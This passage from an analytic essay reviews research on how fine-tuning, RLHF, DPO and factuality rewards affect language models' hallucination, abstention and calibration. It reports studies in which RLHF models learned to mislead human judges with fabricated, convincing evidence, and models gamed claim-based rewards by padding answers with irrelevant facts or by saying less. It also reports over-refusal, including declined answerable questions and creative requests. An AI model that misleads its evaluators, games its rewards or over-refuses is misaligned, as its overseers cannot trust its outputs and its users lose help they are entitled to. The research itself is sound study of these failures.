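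| 100% | 97 | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 45 | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 22 | 4 | 39.1% |

This is the most direct evidence for claim 1 so far. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, a control that Wee and Baghdadi lacked. Yet refusals on biographies fell from 214 to 13 when half of the statements in the other training answers were unknown to the base model. Interference between old and new facts would explain extra errors, but it doesn't obviously explain why a model refuses less often.

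Kang and colleagues' blind-guess hypothesis does explain this result. If the training data contain answers to some unfamiliar questions and refusals for others, unfamiliarity no longer predicts a refusal, and the model learns to answer. The experiment used only one base model and one dataset, and the answers with no known statements were also shorter, averaging 12.6 statements compared with 16.5.

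### Refusals on other kinds of question

Becker and colleagues also used UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. They report precision and recall for refusals. Because the two groups are the same size, we can also calculate the share of answerable questions each model declined from those figures.

| Why the unanswerable questions have no answer | Unanswerable questions declined: original answers | Unanswerable questions declined: Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions declined: original answers | Answerable questions declined: Recall Rewrite |
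|---|---|---|---|---|
| They assume something false | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| They ask about an invented concept | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Made-up words replace some nouns | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite made the model decline more questions in both groups, and the share of answerable questions it declined roughly doubled in every test. That increase overstates the over-refusal, because a 4-billion-parameter model may be unable to answer some questions that have answers, but the added caution clearly caused some over-refusal.

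General ability changed little, with the average score over four tests of coding, school math, instruction following and common misconceptions falling from 69.8 to 68.9. The largest drop, about three points on instruction following, came from refusals. The model declined 30 of the 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. Some of the 302 refusals in its training data were replies to such requests, including one for a funny joke, so the model had copied mistakes made in rewriting the data.

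### What relabeling costs

An "I don't know" label can become wrong during fine-tuning if the model learns to answer the question. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the MMLU questions it already answered best and then retested it. Its chance of being right rose on 69 percent of the questions where it had been below 50 percent. Not all of these will have risen above 50 percent, so 69 percent is an upper limit on the share of "I don't know" labels that this training made wrong. They propose running such a trial first and dropping the "I don't know" label from any question on which the model improves.

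They found that near-identical questions are a second cause of over-refusal. If a model gets one question right and a very similar one wrong, the two get opposite labels, and training pushes the model to decline both. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, relabeling by correctness cut accuracy on TriviaQA from 45 to 29 percent. Some of the lost answers were lucky guesses that a careful model should give up, but a fall of more than a third is too large for lucky guesses alone to explain.

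The cutoff also matters. Cheng and colleagues required ten right answers out of ten. A question that the model has an 80 percent chance of answering correctly meets that cutoff only about 11 percent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), so about nine in ten such questions are labeled "I don't know". The number of refusals in the training data has a large effect too. When Becker and colleagues cut that number from 302 to 100, the model's refusals on biographies fell from 252 to 66.

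How much a model seems to know depends on how the developer tests it. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that Llama 3 8B's top answer was right for 17 percent of questions drawn from the database DBpedia, while its top five included the right answer for 58 percent. *Inside-Out* (2025) sampled 1,000 answers per question and found that scores computed from the network's internal state revealed 40 percent more knowledge on average than scores based on its outputs. In extreme cases, the internal scores identified the right answer perfectly, although the model almost never produced it. Labeling such a question "I don't know" accurately reflects what the model says, but it also trains the model to stop attempting an answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting a fact as known only if the model answers correctly across differently worded questions.

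The probing in Recall Rewrite made noticeable errors. About 19 percent of the statements it removed had no contradicting replies, and about 5 percent had at least six supporting replies out of ten. One removed statement was that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. The base model gave the right year in nine of ten replies, but the questions also asked for the city, and it named the wrong one three times. The rewriter also made errors when it replaced answers with refusals. Of the 302 refusals, 114 replaced answers that had lost at most a quarter of their knowledge-dependent statements, and 7 replaced answers that had lost none, one of which was the solution to a logic puzzle about pizzas.

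It's unclear how well learned abstention generalizes to new kinds of questions. Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that generalizes across tasks. After R-Tuning, LLaMA-7B declined 97 percent of questions with false premises, compared with 18 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. But a model that declined every question would score 100 percent on that test. On fact questions from subject areas left out of training, LLaMA-13B ranked its answers by confidence better after R-Tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning, while LLaMA-7B ranked them worse.

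*Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) reports that supervised training for honesty often generalizes poorly. *AbstentionBench* (2025) followed an open model, Tülu, through its training stages. Supervised fine-tuning improved abstention on most kinds of question but sharply reduced it on questions that left out necessary information. Tülu's training data weren't matched to what it knew, so this is only indirect evidence about relabeling, but it suggests that a model needs examples of each reason for declining to answer.

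Cost is a smaller obstacle than Kang and colleagues expected. The Recall Rewrite dataset cost $44 in API fees, about 1.3 cents per example, plus the computation for the base model's replies. At that rate, a million examples would cost about $13,000. For a second base model, a developer could reuse the questions and pay API fees only for the judging and rewriting, about $14 of the $44. Becker and colleagues still consider the method too expensive for large training sets, and they expect good questions to be harder to write for complex answers.

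### What is left of the case for reinforcement learning

A defender of claim 2 could reply that this method is no longer imitation in the sense Schulman and Goldberg meant, because it uses feedback. The last step is ordinary supervised training, but the developer first samples the model's own answers, grades them, and uses the grades to choose the training targets.

By the earlier threshold formula, relabeling with a cutoff of t gives each question the same best reply as a reward with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues' rule requires ten correct answers out of ten, so a question the model gets right 93 percent of the time has about an even chance of passing. A cutoff of 93 percent corresponds to a penalty of about 14. They also trained one model on the labels from every cutoff, with a confidence level stated in the prompt, so that a user could make it more or less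 cautious without retraining.

The reply is fair, and it narrows claim 2 to people who write answers without testing the model first.

Reinforcement learning still has the advantage of continuing feedback. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes R-Tuning, which takes its labels from the starting model's answers, and TruthRL, which uses a ternary reward to score each new answer during training. TruthRL's scores therefore stay up to date as the model changes. A developer could probe the model again every few hundred steps of supervised training, but that would effectively be reinforcement learning.

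Scores can also penalize needless refusals, which supervised training can't do. Cheng and colleagues built their DPO pairs from the answers of a model fine-tuned on half of the data. For known questions, the preferred reply was a correct answer and the rejected one was "I don't know". These pairs directly trained the model not to over-refuse, which probably explains why preference training reduced the problem.

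Reinforcement learning often starts from a supervised model and can inherit its faults. *Abstain-R1* (2026) begins training with supervised examples, about half of them unanswerable questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports poor results when reinforcement learning followed an R-Tuning-style stage. The researchers blame a supervised dataset dominated by "I don't know" answers, which badly hurt accuracy before reinforcement learning began. They suggest limiting such examples to 20 or 30 percent.

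Becker and colleagues provide a rough comparison of the two approaches on the same base model, OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published a version after each training stage.

| Version of OLMo 3 7B | WildHalu: supported statements | Biographies: supported statements | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: number of supported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after supervised training | 77.9% | 30.7% | 9 | 4,638 |
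| Official, after DPO | 76.6% | 45.7% | 200 | 5,230 |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 51.8% | 229 | 4,860 |
| Open Assistant, original answers | 77.9% | 37.3% | 3 | 5,347 |
| Open Assistant, Recall Rewrite | 82.7% | 47.3% | 120 | 3,730 |

Recall Rewrite did better than every official version on WildHalu. On biographies, the official model learned to decline far more often and still produced slightly more true statements than before, while Recall Rewrite reduced the model's true statements by 30 percent. Most of the official model's gain came from DPO, before the reinforcement learning stage. Recall Rewrite and the official versions used different training data, so we can't tell from the table which approach is better. Becker and colleagues also didn't test whether the gains add up when later stages start from a knowledge-aligned model.

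## Before and after human-feedback training: InstructGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI compared its models before and after RLHF for InstructGPT in 2022 and for GPT-4 in 2023. Both comparisons bear on claim 4, that RLHF as developers practice it rewards abstaining over a wrong answer. The results are mixed. InstructGPT made things up more than twice as often as a model with supervised training alone on one test, but gave far fewer false answers on another.

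### What the 2022 hallucination rates measured

OpenAI announced InstructGPT on 27 January 2022 in the post *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which reported that the new models made up facts less often than GPT-3, the base model. OpenAI gave hallucination rates of 41.4 percent for GPT-3, 7.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 17.2 percent for InstructGPT. In the introduction to the paper, published that March, Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT only with GPT-3, at 21 and 41 percent. The post and the paper give different rates for InstructGPT, but both are more than double the 7.8 percent reported for supervised fine-tuning.

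These rates cover only what the paper calls closed-domain tasks, which are based on a supplied text and made up about 12 percent of the test prompts. They exclude open questions, which a model has to answer from memory, although customers asked these nearly five times as often as questions about a supplied text.

The supervised model's low hallucination rate is therefore compatible with Schulman's argument, which concerns answers from memory. Goldberg wrote that supervised training is very effective on tasks based on a supplied text.

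The result is harder to reconcile with claim 4. Raters can catch invented facts most easily in closed-domain tasks, because the source text is on the screen. If training on a reward built from human rankings produced more invented facts there than supervised training did, it's hard to see why it would produce fewer on questions where raters would have to look up the answer. One likely reason for the result is that contractors prioritized truthfulness over helpfulness in the final evaluations but not when ranking the training outputs.

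The supervised and RLHF models also differ in more than reinforcement learning. The supervised model in the results had trained on the demonstrations for 16 passes. The RLHF models started from a different supervised model, which had trained for two passes with 10 percent pretraining text mixed in. OpenAI also mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning to keep its scores on standard language tests from falling. This keeps the model closer to GPT-3, which had the highest hallucination rate.

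Length could also matter, because a shorter summary has less room for invented details. The contractors' demonstrations averaged 38 tokens, and half had 18 or fewer, so the supervised model learned to be brief. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it wrote very short or degenerate replies on a different test, for toxic language. Counting inventions per statement would separate brevity from accuracy, but the paper reports scores for whole outputs.

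### The dispute of April 2023

A commenter on Goldberg's essay pointed to the paper's chart of hallucination rates, in which the supervised models hallucinated less than the base models and both kinds of RLHF model, trained with and without the pretraining text. The commenter was puzzled that people were now saying the opposite, and noted that Schulman had co-written the paper.

Another commenter, defending RLHF, called the chart misleading because it pools three model sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters). The commenter said that in the paper's appendix, the supervised model hallucinated less than the RLHF model only at 175 billion parameters, and that this lead was smaller than the RLHF model's lead on other measures, such as following the instruction and respecting explicit constraints.

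According to its caption, the chart does pool the model sizes, because there were too few ratings to split. But the defender's account is hard to reconcile with the pooled numbers. OpenAI's rates for the supervised model and InstructGPT differ by 9.4 points, and these rates are probably also pooled, since the GPT-3 rate matches the paper's. If the three sizes counted equally and the two smaller ones showed no gap, the gap at 175 billion parameters would be about 28 points. So either the supervised models were also ahead at a smaller size, or the gap at the largest size was huge, or the sizes counted very unequally.

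The other measures don't help the defense much. The defender counted failures to follow instructions as hallucinations, but a summary can exceed its word limit without making a false statement. And even if the gap existed only in the largest model, it would still be a problem for RLHF, since developers mostly care about their largest models.

The critic was right about the chart, but a different test in the same paper shows what RLHF did to answers from memory.

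### TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. According to *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023), it has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance, models often repeat popular false beliefs when answering them, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. Graders mark each answer as true or untrue and as informative or not, so "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative.

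Ouyang and colleagues tested each model with an ordinary prompt containing six solved examples, and also with an added instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Models trained for grading scored the answers. The rates below are for the largest models, and the last two columns are calculated by subtraction from the paper's figures.

| Prompt | 175B model | True and informative | True but uninformative | Untrue |
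|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | GPT-3 | 25.1% | 3.3% | 71.6% |
| Ordinary | Supervised | 27.1% | 24.4% | 48.5% |
| Ordinary | RLHF, no pretraining text | 75.2% | 0.3% | 24.5% |
| Ordinary | InstructGPT | 68.9% | 2.3% | 28.8% |
| Cautious | GPT-3 | 24.2% | 19.6% | 56.2% |
| Cautious | Supervised | 20.6% | 64.6% | 14.8% |
| Cautious | RLHF, no pretraining text | 58.8% | 35.6% | 5.6% |
| Cautious | InstructGPT | 31.5% | 29.5% | 39.0% |

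With the ordinary prompt, InstructGPT gave untrue answers to 29 percent of the questions, compared with 48.5 percent for the supervised model, and more than doubled the share of answers that were both true and informative. It did this without abstaining, while the supervised model avoided answering about a quarter of the questions.

The cautious prompt changes the order. InstructGPT gave untrue answers to 39 percent of the questions and the supervised model to 15 percent. Much of the supervised model's advantage came from uninformative answers, but it also did better on the questions each model attempted, with about 42 percent untrue against 55 percent for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that with this prompt their RLHF models tend to be truthful and uninformative rather than confidently wrong. The automatic grades support this for the version trained without pretraining text, which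 had the lowest error rate in the table, but not for InstructGPT itself. So whether RLHF included pretraining text made more difference than the choice between supervised training and RLHF.

The difference also depended on model size. With the ordinary prompt, InstructGPT's share of true answers was 2.7 percentage points lower than the supervised model's at 1.3 billion parameters, 4 points higher at 6 billion and almost 20 points higher at 175 billion.

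I think TruthfulQA is only weak evidence for or against Schulman's argument. A large model has usually seen both the myth about coughing and its correction in training, and RLHF can teach it to repeat the correction because raters who have been told to value truth will often recognize a myth. But when the question is who won an obscure engineering award, the model may never have learned the right answer.

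### GPT-4: worse calibration, fewer false answers

In OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, the pretrained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, but post-training weakened the match considerably. On TruthfulQA, the pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the model after RLHF was much better. Post-training included supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison can't show how much of either change came from reinforcement learning.

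The two results don't conflict, because calibration depends on the probability that a model gives to its answer and a truthfulness score only on whether the answer is true. The InstructGPT objective shows how training can push them apart. Ignoring the pretraining text, the distribution of responses that maximizes reward minus the drift penalty is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_SFT(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Each response keeps its probability from the supervised model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so a reward advantage of just 0.1 multiplies the odds of one response over another by e⁵, or about 148. Under the preference rule from the first section, labelers would choose the higher-reward response only 52.5 percent of the time with a gap that small, so training can turn a barely detectable preference among labelers into near certainty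 in the model.

Suppose a model splits its probability 60 to 40 between two answers on each of 100 questions, and its favorite is right on 60 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that labelers slightly prefer the right answer on 80 of the questions and the wrong one on the other 20, always by a reward gap of 0.1. At the optimum, the model puts at least 99 percent of its probability on whichever answer the labelers prefer. Its accuracy rises from 60 to 80 percent, but its confidence rises from 60 to at least 99 percent, so it becomes badly overconfident. On the 20 questions where labelers prefer the wrong answer, it almost never gives the right one, even if asked again.

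Real training runs stop short of this optimum, so the effect is smaller in practice. But any reward that isn't tied to the model's own uncertainty will sharpen its probabilities in this way, even if labelers don't prefer a confident tone.

Newer models are overconfident too, at least on TruthfulQA. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports the expected calibration error of six chat models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. The error ranged from 30 points for the smallest Qwen model to 47 for one twice its size.

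The Brier scores, which average the squared difference between confidence and outcome, ranged from 0.35 to 0.48. A model that assigned 50 percent confidence to every answer would score 0.25, so on these questions the models' confidence was worse than no information. The paper's correction reduced the calibration error to between 5 and 25 points, but no Brier score fell below 0.25. These scores cover only finished models, not the versions before RLHF, so they show that the problem persists but not what causes it.

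Models still show some signs of uncertainty after post-training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), a study of how to elicit confidence estimates from models trained with human feedback, found that GPT-3.5 expressed less confidence on TruthfulQA's trick questions than on ordinary trivia and science questions, and that the difference was larger for GPT-4. Schulman's remedy depends on a signal like this, although a signal that differs between datasets may not be precise enough to distinguish individual questions.

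### What raters do with confidence and hedging

A rater who can't check an answer has to judge it by how it reads. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies which found that people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed responses when these are assertive, flattering or long. For the effect of assertive wording, it cites *Human feedback is not gold standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023).

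Whether this bias is enough to reverse the reward depends on how often raters can check. Suppose that raters comparing a confident wrong answer with "I don't know" spot the error in a fraction v of cases and then choose "I don't know". In the remaining cases they choose the confident answer with probability a. The wrong answer wins more than half of the comparisons when

(1 − v) · a > 1/2

Suppose raters compare a confident wrong answer with "I don't know." If they prefer the confident answer 80 percent of the time when they can't check it, the wrong answer wins most comparisons unless they spot at least 37.5 percent of errors. If they prefer it half the time or less, "I don't know" wins at least half the comparisons, however few errors they spot.

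Telling raters to value caution did not reliably fix this in InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues had instructed their contractors to reward epistemic humility, and they suspected this was partly why the model hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved, though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered theories it attributed to "some experts".

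I think the pumpkin and sock examples have the same cause. A rater who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can't reward hedging only on the wrong ones. Instructions can raise or lower how much the rater likes hedging in general, which raises or lowers how much the model hedges on all its answers. This is the same problem as in claim 2, except with a rater instead of a demonstrator.

OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluations made finer distinctions. Under them, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the output should refute the premise rather than reply that "It's not totally clear". To apply that rule, a rater has to know that she never went to jail.

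### How RLHF made wrong answers harder to catch

Schulman suspected that RLHF rewards whatever sounds right. Wen and colleagues measured how much this happens by having people judge a model's answers before and after RLHF.

Their main task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. They first trained Llama 2 7B to imitate answers and arguments, then applied PPO with one of two reward models. They trained one reward model on human judgments of such arguments, collected without a time limit, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the replies of two models.

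A second task was programming. In a pilot, the researchers saw that people check programs with two or three simple tests, so they set the reward to 1 for a program that passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

Thirty-five people recruited on Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the question-answering outputs. They had three minutes per question, with the passage available, and earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten computing students judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run the code. The judges saw 250 questions per task and didn't know which outputs came from the model after RLHF.

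| Task and reward | Judges' errors before RLHF | Judges' errors after RLHF | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely made the models more accurate, but judges approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. After RLHF with the first reward, judges choosing between two options were wrong more than half the time. Lower effort does not explain the errors, since judges used the full three minutes for both models, and on programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF. Depending on the setup, 71 to 90 percent of judges made more errors when evaluating the RLHF model.

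Before RLHF, the model often argued for one option and ended up defending the other, so its mistakes were easy to see. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent. Both versions invented evidence, but judges found the RLHF version's invented evidence more convincing. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the judge agreed because of the statistics.

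By the earlier calculation, careless raters have to catch more than half of all wrong answers before honesty can be the better strategy, if the penalty is 1. In the first setup, raters caught 59 percent before RLHF and 35 percent after it. In the Chatbot Arena setup, they caught 53 percent before and 30 percent after. On programs, they still caught 52 percent after RLHF. So on the questions, RLHF lowered the catch rate from above that threshold to below it. A developer could compensate with a larger penalty, but in the first setup the minimum penalty would rise from about 0.7 to about 1.9.

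This matters because companies collect ratings in rounds. Ouyang and colleagues describe repeating the cycle by collecting new comparisons of the latest model's outputs and training a new reward model on them. Most of their comparisons came from supervised models, and only some from RLHF models. If Wen and colleagues are right, ratings from later rounds are less reliable.

The study is limited as evidence about hallucination because the models were given the passage and couldn't abstain, and three minutes is too short to read 5,000 tokens carefully. A patient rater with a search engine would do better. The study also used 7-billion-parameter models, and we don't know whether a much larger model would mislead people more or simply be right more often.

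Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), who developed the FLAME method that Becker and colleagues tested, observed that the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning fails to make models more factual and often leads them to make more false statements. They traced causes to both stages.

Wen and colleagues also ran the control that matters most for claims 3 and 4. They repeated the training with a reward for being correct instead of one that imitates human judgment. The models then became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled the judges far less often. Reinforcement learning was the same in both cases, so the human-feedback reward caused the worse results.

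## Preference training that rewards factual accuracy

Wen and colleagues could reward correctness directly because each of their questions had one right option. A biography, by contrast, makes a dozen or more claims, some true and some false, and professional fact-checkers need about nine minutes to check one biography. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* automated the checking and used the results as preferences, with no human ratings. The experiment shows the effect of preference training when the score tracks factual accuracy rather than human raters' preferences.

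### From claims to pairs

The team had Meta's Llama 1 7B write ten short biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of 900 questions about common medical conditions. GPT-3.5 then split each response into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".

They scored the claims in two ways. The first was FActScore, which Kang and colleagues also used. A small fact-checking model compared each claim with Wikipedia, and a response's score was the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported. The second method needed no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, Llama 1 answered it 20 times, and the claim's score was the share of answers in the largest matching group. For example, if 16 of the 20 answers to "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" are "cello", the score is 0.8. The question has to be specific, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might also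 get the answer "basketball".

The confidence score measures how consistent the model's answers are, not whether the claim matches them. A biography that called Ma a flutist would get the same 0.8 for that claim. The score therefore favors responses that stay on subjects on which the model's answers are consistent, and it may miss false claims about those subjects.

The team averaged the scores within each response and paired every response with every other response to the same prompt, dropping ties. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so 296 people gave up to 13,320. They fine-tuned the model on all the sampled responses, good and bad, and then applied DPO with this loss for each pair:

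−log σ( β · [ log π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ] )

Here y_w is the higher-scoring response, y_l is the lower-scoring one, π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the supervised model, and β sets how closely π stays to π_ref. When training starts, the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. With β at 1, doubling the probability of y_w and halving that of y_l lowers the loss to about 0.22.

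### Fewer errors without fewer facts

The supervised baseline learned from the same responses without the ranking, so any difference between it and the DPO models comes from the preferences. The team also tested Meta's RLHF-trained chat model and two methods that change how a trained model generates text. Inference-time intervention (ITI) shifts the network's internal activations in a direction associated with true claims, and DOLA contrasts the predictions of different layers.

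| Llama 2 7B version | Biographies: correct claims | Biographies: wrong claims | Medical answers: correct claims | Medical answers: wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Supervised, with ITI | 18.5 | 5.8 | 11.0 | 4.1 |
| Supervised, with DOLA | 13.4 | 5.8 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| Meta's chat model (RLHF) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| DPO, Wikipedia scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
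| DPO, confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

DPO with Wikipedia-based scores cut wrong claims by about 60 percent on biographies and half on medical questions, and it raised the number of correct claims on both. The chat model made more correct claims about people than the DPO model, but three times as many wrong ones. DPO with confidence scores worked less well, and on Llama 1 it raised the number of wrong medical claims from 6.3 to 6.9.

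Some of the improvement came from correcting errors rather than omitting them. The supervised Llama 1 wrote that the businessman Mukesh Ambani was born in Mumbai, while both DPO versions correctly gave Aden, in Yemen. The DPO models also wrote somewhat more tersely and less conversationally.

Because FActScore both ranked the training pairs and graded the results, the team hired people to check responses against Wikipedia. On biographies, human-rated accuracy rose from 58 to 85 percent, about the same gain as on FActScore. On medical answers, human-rated accuracy rose by 18 points, and FActScore overstated the gain at 27.

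The gains were smaller when the team started from the chat model. Wrong claims per biography fell from 6.4 to 4.1, but wrong claims per medical answer fell only from 5.5 to 5.25, and correct claims fell by the same amount. Amatya and colleagues also found little improvement when they applied such methods to a model that Meta had already trained as an assistant.

### How ordinary training adds false claims

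An assistant also has to write stories and follow instructions, so its developers can't train it on accuracy alone. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao et al., 2024) examines where in ordinary training false claims increase.

The first experiments used biographies and Llama 2 7B. In one set of DPO pairs, the preferred responses were written with retrieved documents and the rejected ones from the model's memory. The preferred responses were more accurate, but training on these pairs increased wrong claims per biography from 23.7 to 34.9. When both responses came from the model's memory and were ranked by FActScore, DPO reduced errors from 21.8 to 20.7. A true response can therefore be a bad training target if the model couldn't have written it unaided. Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model relies on the same principle.

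Lin and colleagues then trained Llama 2 70B as a general assistant. They trained the ordinary version on human answers to 3,200 Open Assistant prompts, then used DPO on its own responses, which the model had rated for how well they followed the instructions.

| Llama 2 70B version | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with example biographies in the prompt | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1 |
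| Ordinary supervised training | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7 |
| Ordinary supervised training, then ordinary DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3 |
| FLAME supervised training | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5 |
| FLAME supervised training, then FLAME DPO | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9 |

Ordinary supervised training added 5.8 correct claims and 13.3 wrong ones to the average biography, and ordinary DPO added another 3.5 and 8.2. At both stages, about 30 percent of the net additional claims were true. The instruction-following reward favored long, detailed answers, which led the model to add claims it was less likely to get right. Whether ordinary DPO hurts accuracy depends partly on the measure. On fact-seeking prompts from AlpacaFarm, it raised the share of true claims from 38.6 to 41.6 percent but also raised the number of wrong ones from 29.0 to 34.6.

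FLAME first has the model sort prompts by whether they call for facts. The supervised stage uses ten answers sampled from the base model for each factual prompt and keeps the human answers for the rest. At the DPO stage, FLAME adds a second set of preference pairs for the factual prompts, matching the most accurate of several responses with the least accurate. It discards a pair if the two responses' scores for following the instruction differ by more than half a point on a five-point scale.

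FLAME's final model made 6.5 fewer wrong claims per biography than the ordinary model and slightly more correct ones. GPT-4 rated the two about equally good at following instructions. But FLAME's model still made twice as many wrong claims as the base model, so it only partly offset the increase caused by training for helpfulness.

### How models game a claim-by-claim reward

Unlike DPO, online reinforcement learning scores new responses throughout training. This was impractical for long answers when fact-checking took minutes per response. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, researchers at Meta cut the time the fact-checking tool VeriScore needs per response from two minutes to under five seconds. They then used online reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, and compared it with a DPO-trained model on six sets of fact-seeking prompts. GPT-4o judged whether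 each trained model's answers were better than the original model's.

| Training | Share of claims that were true | Correct claims per answer | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Online, accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Online, accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Online, accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
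| Online, all three, with a high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

DPO made the model as accurate as online training did, but GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answers to the DPO model's. The DPO pairs were chosen for accuracy, with a limit on differences in length but no check on relevance. DPO's win rate was 17 points below the best model's. Online training with an accuracy-only reward closed about 6 of those points, and adding relevance to the reward closed the other 11. Most of the gap therefore comes from what the reward measured, though the researchers didn't test DPO with pairs matched for relevance.

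Their full reward was

F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · J

where F is the number of true claims, T is the number of all claims, and J is 1 if a judge model prefers the response to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control detail and relevance.

The first term alone can make a model say less. Adding a claim with probability p of being true raises the term's expected value only if p is greater than F / (T + 1). A response with 30 true claims out of 40 gains only from claims that are more than 73 percent likely to be true. If all 40 are true, the threshold is almost 98 percent, so an accurate model is pushed to leave out claims it is 95 percent sure of. Adding the detail term with λ at 0.1 lowers the threshold in the first example to about 65 percent. Under Kang and colleagues' reward, the threshold is 60 percent whatever else the response contains.

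Rewarding detail also let models score well by adding correct but irrelevant facts. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", one early model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that specifics about his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored high on both accuracy and detail, although the user learned almost nothing about Wildes. Such padding explains why adding the detail reward to the accuracy reward raised both accuracy and the number of correct claims but lowered the win rate from 43.5 to 36.9 percent. Li and colleagues added a general quality score and a length penalty to their factuality reward, alongside the checklist described earlier.

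Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, tried a simpler reward. A checking model compares the whole response with retrieved documents and assigns 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Unlike the usual binary reward, this one also gives 1 to "I don't know". They compared it with other training methods on Qwen3 8B, which had already gone through full post-training.

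| Training | Share of claims that were false, long answers | Score on AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Supervised, on the most accurate of eight responses | 60.9% | 55.7 |
| DPO on accuracy pairs | 53.4% | 53.0 |
| Online, judge of general quality | 65.4% | 55.0 |
| Online, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Online, no contradictions | 37.5% | 53.9 |

Online training with either factual reward reduced false claims far more than DPO or supervised training did, which is more direct evidence for reinforcement learning than the Meta comparison. Chen and colleagues point out that even the best of eight responses contains errors, which supervised training and DPO both teach the model to reproduce. Training with the judge of general quality as the reward made false claims more common, as ordinary DPO did in FLAME.

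A model can also exploit the no-contradiction reward by making fewer claims, since each extra claim can only add a chance of failure. If each claim is 95 percent likely to be right, independently of the others, a response with 30 claims passes 21 percent of the time and one with 10 passes 60 percent. Only the penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps answers informative. When Chen and colleagues set that penalty too low, the model wrote very short answers, and tripling the penalty fixed the problem.

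### Knowing when to stop, or saying less

With the no-contradiction reward, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all the claims the model dropped were false. If it had shortened its answers without any sense of which claims were doubtful, it would have lost true and false claims in the same proportion, leaving about 4 correct ones.

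Results were similar on short questions. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, the trained model declined 55 percent, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 22 to 40 percent. When Chen and colleagues made it answer every question, it was right as often as before training, so training hadn't added or removed knowledge. The model had learned to use a signal of which questions it could answer correctly, which is what Schulman expected reinforcement learning to teach.

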